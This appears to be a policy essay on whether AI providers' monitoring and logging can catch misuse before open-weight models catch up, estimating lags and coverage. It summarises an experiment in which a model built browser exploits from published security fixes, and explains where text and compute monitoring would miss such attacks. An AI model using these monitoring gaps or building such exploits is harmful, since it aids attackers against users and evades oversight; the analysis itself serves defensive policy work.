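In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap, so nobody could restrict these abilities to well-meaning people any longer. I think that was premature, because the best open model AISI had tested by then matched closed models from February or earlier, not Mythos Preview. By the autumn Uren's argument was much stronger, at least for Mythos Preview's abilities.

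How useful the time is also depends on how fast defenders can act. A software company can fix a security flaw within days of learning about it, though users may take much longer to install the update. A government can't develop, test and stockpile a vaccine in five months. So the argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, where the wait for open models may be about as short but preparation takes years.

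Success in hacking depends largely on whether the attacker's tools are better than the defender's. Mozilla observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and each reset gives defenders with the newest closed model another head start. A pathogen recipe, by contrast, only has to be good enough, so once an open model can supply one, later improvements in closed models don't help.

### Months of coverage for a new ability

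The measured lags allow a rough forecast of when someone will be able to use a new ability through a model that nobody monitors. For example, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC announced this on December 1.

A provider also needs time to learn what misuse of the new ability looks like and to train a classifier for it. Suppose this takes a month. The useful period is then

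months of useful coverage = lag − 1

| Lag | An open model catches up | Useful coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days, as for Kimi's general ability | Early February 2027 | About 1 month |
| 4 months, the low end for hacking | Early April 2027 | 3 months |
| 7 months, the high end for hacking | Early July 2027 | 6 months |
| 12 months, the high end for a gaming card | Early December 2027 | 11 months |

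The 64-day figure is probably too pessimistic, because Kimi itself took about five months to match a closed model on long attacks. Three to six months is a more reasonable estimate. A monitored provider could gain more time by starting early, since a developer normally tests a model before releasing it and could have the classifier ready on the day of release.

These dates assume that the next jump spreads as fast as the last one. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the jumps closed models had made in the spring, and at least one open model did.

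Coverage doesn't drop to zero when an open model catches up. Some misusers won't notice, or they'll find the closed model easier to use. Suppose coverage of a new kind of attack is 90% for the first five months and 40% for the rest of the year:

(5 × 90% + 7 × 40%) ÷ 12 ≈ 61%

If the lag shrinks to two months, the average falls to 48%. If the lag stays at five months but only 20% of misusers remain afterwards instead of 40%, the average falls to 49%. In this example, the share of misusers who stay once they have an alternative matters about as much as the length of the lag. Researchers have measured the lag many times but never the share who stay.

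### Whether heavy use keeps misuse in data centres

One objection is that a downloaded model isn't enough to get the best results. Those take a lot of extra computing per answer, more than a single gaming graphics card can provide, so anyone who wants them will need a data centre, where someone can notice what they're doing.

The objection is partly right. At 50 tokens a second, a gaming card would need about 23 days to write 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one attempt on its simulated networks. The actual time would be shorter, because an agent reads most of its tokens, and reading is faster than writing. But a gang that wants to attack hundreds of companies in a week, as some of the attackers the NCSC describes seem to, will have to rent machines or buy access to a model.

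AI use in a data centre may still go unmonitored, however. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

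Each attack took about $1,000 of computing. At $3 per chip-hour, that is 333 chip-hours, or eight chips for less than two days. This is "a large amount of inference" for a chatbot user but a tiny order for a cloud company, and the customer could be using it for almost anything. The work would have happened in a data centre, but monitoring the text or the amount of computing would not have revealed the attack.

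Extra computing can also help people avoid closed models. Goemans and colleagues describe a 4-billion-parameter model that matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers had it combine and improve many attempts at an answer. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 2 gigabytes, so it could fit on a phone. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A misuser can therefore make up for a weaker model by waiting longer, and Goemans and colleagues expect some to do this rather than try to trick a closed model.

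This works only within limits. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. It had tokens left, but more computing didn't help. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

Data-centre monitoring can still reach fast attacks on many victims with the strongest models, because those attackers need a lot of chips for inference and lose the most if they have to settle for a worse model. It can't reach dangerous advice in the same way, because that takes only a few thousand tokens. A lone attacker with $1,000 and a couple of days falls between these cases, and the Firefox experiment suggests that there could be many such attackers.

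### Whether logging drives misusers away

Coverage has been falling so far because of things providers don't control, but strict logging might lower it further. A criminal who learns that a provider keeps every conversation for 30 days has a reason to try an open model instead. Ansari cites an argument that restricting access to open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere, and the same could be true of logging.

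That argument is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. The NCSC has seen attackers use open models, but it describes those models as "cheap" and "capable", neither of which concerns logging. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, and GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. An attacker who switches from Claude to GLM may be avoiding the price, the refusals, the logs or all three.

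The known cases of people switching don't settle it either. Zhipu's staff and the bird flu researcher were avoiding refusals, and they still used closed models whose providers could record them. The businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule were avoiding a log, but they were honest and could use another closed provider.

Honest users also have good reasons to prefer private models. AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, among the benefits of open weights. If strict logging leads hospitals and law firms to use open models, more companies will offer to install and run those models privately, and misusers will find it easier to run them privately too.

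It is possible to work out how much displacement would make logging counterproductive. Suppose coverage is 50% and a provider without logs, using only live classifiers, recognises 20% of the misuse it handles. It finds 10% of all harmful use. With logs it keeps 80% of the records and recognises 40% of the misuse in them, as in the first example, so it finds 32% of what it handles. To do worse than before, coverage would have to fall below

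10% ÷ 32% ≈ 31%

More than a third of the misusers would have to leave because of the logs. That seems like a lot, given that many of them already put up with bans, refusals and identity checks. But the ones who check the retention policy first are probably the more careful ones. If careful misusers do more damage than the rest, a scheme can find more misusers than before and still miss more of the damage.

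If logging improved detection only slightly, much less displacement would cancel the gain. A provider that went from recognising 20% of misusers to 22% would lose the whole gain if one misuser in eleven left. Providers don't publish how much of their detection depends on stored text, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Companies that help hacking victims often recover the attackers' software, including the settings file with the model's name and the address it runs at. If they reported only the name and address for every case, a government could count how many attacks used a closed model, a hosted open one or a private copy. It could then check whether the shares changed after June 2026, when Anthropic started to require logs, or after September, when Anthropic began to grant exemptions.
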